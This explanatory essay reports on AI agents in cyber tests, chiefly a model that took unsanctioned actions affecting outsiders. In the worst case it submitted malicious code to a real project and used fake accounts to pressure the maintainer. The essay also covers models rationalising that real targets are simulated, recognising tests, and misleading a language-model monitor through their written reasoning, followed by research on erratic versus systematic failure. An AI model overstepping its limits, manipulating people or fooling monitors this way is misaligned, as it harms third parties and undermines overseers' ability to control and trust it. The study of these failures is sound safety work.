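In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave models internet access in its cyber tests deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and traced them to agents under test.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

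In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that case for UK AISI. They took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

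With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped the model from publishing its package. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic's line appeared immediately before the decision, while the UK AISI additions were in a summary that could be followed by up to 50 more turns. Anthropic's own reminders had lost much of their effect after three turns.

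Other models had a similar gap between judgement and action. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues tested frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But the result depends on the wording of the question. When the models were asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

A model can give the right answer when asked and then do the wrong thing without rationalising. Among the models that attacked, the reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. In the other attacking runs, the reasoning never mentioned such harm, so it didn't explain it away. A long task may not make a model consider harm the way a direct question does. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult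 tasks than to direct questions.

The excuses that did appear are better evidence of bias. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for a coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files, so the file doesn't favour either conclusion. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions. But the maintainer was real, and the researchers may have missed bad arguments for that conclusion, since a bad argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true.

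### Whether newer models improved or recognised the test

Newer models generally did better. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the UK AISI case from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In a simulated exercise Anthropic built for its September post, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. But when Anthropic replayed the moment at which the internal research model turned on its neighbours, Opus 5 went ahead nearly every time.

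Anthropic's leading explanation is better training. Anthropic scored models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4 and Opus 5 about 1.7. Opus 5 had averaged about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning, and adding more environments designed to teach alignment also lowered the scores. But Anthropic couldn't identify what had caused the bias, and Mythos Preview had scored better than its successor, Mythos 5, so the improvement wasn't steady.

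Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise test awareness more. Opus 5.5 never attacked in their replays, but its reasoning more often mentioned that the situation might be a test of its alignment. They think this may partly explain its good behaviour. The two explanations are compatible, because a model may have improved for both reasons, and training may itself have made it better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's news article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents them as a disagreement.

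Suspecting a test can make a model more or less likely to misbehave. A model has a reason to attack if it thinks nobody will get hurt in a simulation, and a reason to hold back if it thinks the testers want to see whether it attacks. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they said the environment was fake, which it was. Their misconduct may therefore overstate the danger in real use, and Opus 5.5's restraint may understate it.

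Opus 5's falling bias score is inconclusive, because a model that was learning to recognise tests might show the same fall. Excluding runs in which a model mentions a test might not solve this, since a model may suspect one without writing it down. A better experiment would use the same model throughout and vary how realistic the setting seems. If the model attacked more often as signs of an alignment test disappeared, its earlier restraint would have depended on noticing them. UK AISI is working on more realistic simulations. It had to exclude GPT-6 Astra from its replays because that model too often recognised them as simulated.

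Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model writes that nothing in the simulation is real. The July incidents support this recommendation because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing about the real internet.

Outside checks matter because Anthropic was assessing its own products and relied heavily on language models to grade the results. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

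### What a stated belief is evidence of

A model's statements about its situation can affect what it does. When Anthropic started the internal research model's reasoning with a statement that its target was real, the model backed off in every rerun, but it never did so when the statement was that the internet was simulated. A stated belief is therefore useful evidence about what the model will do next in the same transcript. It is much weaker evidence that the model weighed the facts fairly, or that it would say the same thing if asked differently.

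A false statement doesn't prove that the model knew the truth. Anthropic looked for hidden knowledge with a tool that turns a network's internal activations into descriptions in ordinary language. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. But the tool's descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic regards the result as inconclusive. A model can also rationalise without lying. If the drive to finish a task distorts how the model interprets each clue, it may have no accurate belief to hide.

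Stated beliefs can also mislead anyone who relies on them for oversight. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Opus 4.7 behaved as if it had been mistaken, since it mostly held back once it learned that it lacked permission. To test for rationalisation, experimenters have to change what the model stands to gain or lose instead. Anthropic came close to this with the internal research model when it added an instruction saying that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. In every rerun, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The next step would be to ask the model whether the internet it had reached was real, with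 and without the option to quit. If the option alone changed its answer, the need to finish the task had been shaping its belief.

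## Whether errors on long tasks are systematic or erratic

A model with biased reasoning should go wrong in much the same way each time it attempts a task. When the ordering system entered 2 instead of 20, the error was erratic, so comparing several attempts would probably have caught it.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Suppose a hospital needs 10 vials, and three ordering systems each place the order four times.

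| Orders | Average order | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 8, 16, 8, 16 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 0.8 |

*Bias* is the gap between a system's average order and the right one. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the orders from their own average. Together they make up the whole error:

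mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Every order in the top two rows is off by 4, so both systems have an error of 16. But the system that always orders 14 has only bias, while the one that alternates between 6 and 14 has only variance. Hägele and colleagues use *incoherence* to mean the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error.

A low incoherence doesn't identify the cause, since goal misgeneralisation, biased reasoning and a wrong stock count can all produce consistent errors.

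Many tests record only a pass or a fail. If a system passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. Over a set of tests, incoherence is the chance that a rerun would pass a test that the original run failed. It can't be higher than the average pass rate, because failures are concentrated on the harder tests, which a rerun is less likely to pass.

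### Longer attempts vary more

Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also repaired software in the SWE-bench benchmark and answered safety questions, including some about disconnecting the model.

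For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers reran the model and also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt. For the software repairs, they recorded which of the project's tests each repair passed. Open-ended answers about safety had no fixed target, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers differed from one another.

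In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. Both halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

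Averaging several attempts also reduced the error. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. If the system that alternates between 8 and 16 vials made its errors independently, averaging four orders would cut its variance from 16 to 4 and its total error from 20 to 8. Averaging sixteen would cut the variance to 1 and the total error to 5. The total error would never fall below 4, because the bias would remain.

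A hospital could compare sixteen draft orders before sending one. An agent in the middle of a long task usually can't compare attempts this way, because it can't undo the effects of one before trying another.

### Larger models give a mixed picture

The effect of model size depended on the task. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

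The researchers also ran a more controlled experiment, training small networks to imitate an optimiser, a simple program that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. After training, each made 2,048 moves on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

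The networks in this experiment always chose the most probable next digit, so they would have repeated the same path exactly from the same starting point. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points, unlike the variance that emptied the hospital's shelf. A network that reliably missed to the left from one side of the bowl and to the right from the other would count as incoherent, even though each of its errors was repeatable.

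### The case for expecting accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to have. Their summary gives the hypothetical example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper gives two reasons to expect errors on long tasks to be erratic. Small deviations build up over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects them. Also, a language model produces its output step by step without necessarily aiming at anything, and only a vanishingly small fraction of possible systems of this kind consistently pursue one goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay on an internet forum, replies that only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems write grammatical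 English either, yet training produces ones that do. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepts this and says his point is that developers have to work for every such property. That is reasonable, but developers are already working hard to make agents pursue goals over long tasks.

The idea goes back to Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, which proposed that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, people and organisations. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

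The survey is evidence of what a small group of similar people believed, not of how AI systems behave. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that an intelligent agent's plans might seem incoherent to people who couldn't follow them. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* finds his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

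He also accepted that a more intelligent agent could be less coherent and still more effective. An agent with 10 units of ability that applies 90% of it to a goal applies 9 units, while an agent with 100 units that wastes half of them still applies 50.

### What a high ratio can hide

Incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model improves in every respect.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
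|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Large | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The large model has less of both kinds of error, and its total error is a twentieth of the small one's. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives a more extreme example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its incoherence is at least 99.9%, but it rarely makes mistakes, so calling it a hot mess would be misleading. At the other extreme, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an incoherence of zero.

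Sohl-Dickstein replies that the model with tiny errors would still be in a better position than one with mostly systematic errors, because any goal it pursued that it wasn't trained for would differ between runs and over time. But the measure compares the outcomes of separate runs, so it doesn't show that the goal would change during a run. An agent could persistently pursue a harmful plan in one run and behave well in the next.

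On a pass-or-fail score, any harm that occurs in fewer than half of the attempts at a task counts as mostly erratic, whatever caused it. As a rough illustration, Mythos 5 harmed or affected outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs in UK AISI's tests. If all 43 had been attempts at the same task, and those 9 counted as fails, the incoherence would be 34/43, or 79%. But the worst of those 9 runs was hardly aimless, since it was a multi-step attack on a real software project.

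Coherence can mean several things. A member of the research team acknowledged in reply to the forum essay that the word had caused confusion, and that the paper measured only whether errors were consistent across samples, not whether errors within one run were related. The later version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence". *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can repeat its behavior on one task without a coherent strategy across tasks.

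### Whether the experiments support the forecast

Longer and shorter attempts at the same question were about equally accurate. This counts against some critics' view that the link between length and incoherence is trivial because harder tasks naturally cause more random mistakes. Another possible explanation is that a short argument makes only one answer to a question look plausible, while longer arguments could lead to several. The extra variance would then come from the questions, not from how models lose track of a goal. The correlation could still help predict failures, but it wouldn't support the explanation that models are poor at pursuing goals.

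The evidence about model size is weaker. The forum essay points out that among Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence on MMLU fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answers that intelligence and incoherence rose together in two of three kinds of evidence, the survey of opinions and the networks that imitated an optimiser. But the third kind, the direct evidence from language models, is mixed. His more cautious claim, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less incoherent, is well supported.

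Critics also object that the experiments would miss a *deceptive schemer*, a model that behaves well under test and pursues a harmful goal when it expects to succeed. Sohl-Dickstein says that such a model's failures would count as bias, because it would consistently produce an unwanted outcome. That would be true if researchers measured the model in situations where it misbehaved. In ordinary tests, its remaining errors might be random slips, and the high incoherence would be falsely reassuring.

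Hägele and colleagues state another limit that matters at least as much. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = departure from the training objective + departure of that objective from what people intended.

The researchers believe the objectives in their tasks had no meaningful faults, since a multiple-choice question has a right answer. If developers train a very capable model on a bad objective, the researchers expect variance and departures from the objective to shrink, so that most of the remaining error would come from the objective itself. The forecast of accidents therefore doesn't apply to a hospital that scores its ordering system on the wrong thing.

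The best defence of the paper connects it to Soares's argument that skills generalise further than good goals. If he is right, a capable model in an unfamiliar situation should competently pursue a wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did, so its failures should be fairly consistent. Mostly inconsistent failures would be evidence against him. The commenter who makes this argument thinks the paper's evidence for it is extremely weak. That seems right, because few of the tasks gave a model a chance to pursue a different goal.

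### Tests of other and newer models

Later studies have found both kinds of failure. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, repeatedly on the same questions, for 8,000 runs in total. Models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they used at most two different sequences of actions, but only 41–65% of the time where they used four or more. On the 36 hardest questions, however, three of the four models were less accurate when they behaved more consistently. This suggests that errors on hard questions are often systematic.

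*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) lengthened tasks in stages. On tasks that required acting in a simulated physical setting, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, then 26%, then 7%. The standard deviation across three runs rose from about 6 percentage points to 23, then fell back to 6 at the longest length. With a 7% pass rate, incoherence on a pass-or-fail score can't exceed 7%, so at least 93% of the error is bias. That looks like the opposite of the hot mess result. But it doesn't show that the model had a wrong goal, because the model could have failed differently each time and still received the same score.

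Long office tasks in *SaaS-Bench* (2026) produced a similar mixture of erratic and consistent results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got sharply different results in three attempts at handling a staff grievance, while Doubao scored 0.10 in all three attempts at an expenses task. *SaaS-Bench* attributes the variation to early steps that change what is possible later.

Greater capability hasn't brought a matching gain in reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. Their overall score combines consistency with calibration and resistance to disturbances such as faulty tools, so it doesn't isolate erratic errors. They measure the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, so a model that always fails gets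 the same perfect score as one that always succeeds.

### What each kind of failure would require

Suppose 100 hospitals use the same ordering system, and it fails to order antidote at an average of one hospital a night. If the failures are erratic, they are scattered, and a hospital that runs out can usually borrow from a neighbour. If they are systematic, the system might work everywhere for 99 nights, then fail at all 100 hospitals on the night a supplier changes its pack sizes. The average failure rate is the same, but the hospitals can't borrow from each other because they have all run out.

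If most serious failures are erratic, AI safety will have much in common with industrial safety. Developers could compare independent drafts before an agent acts, divide long tasks into stages with checks between them, and restrict irreversible actions. Hägele and colleagues also recommend relatively more research on reward hacking and misstated goals, because these cause errors that averaging can't remove.

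If the most dangerous failures are systematic, a majority vote among copies of a model offers little protection, because the copies will all choose the same wrong action. Developers would need to search for the situations in which a model reliably causes harm, including those where harm would further the model's goals and nothing indicates a test. A low overall error rate would be little reassurance if the tests left out those situations.

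Different erratic failures may need different remedies. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes between an agent that loses track of important information during a long task, one that never looks for it, and one that has it but gives it the wrong weight. The essay suggests repeating the information to the agent just before the decision. If the agent then behaves well, it had probably lost track of the information. The essay predicts that losing track is the most common of the three failures, but reports no experiments.

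Mythos 5's response to reminders fits that description, because a reminder worked far better immediately before an action than three turns earlier. Developers may be able to greatly reduce failures like this just by repeating important instructions throughout the task.
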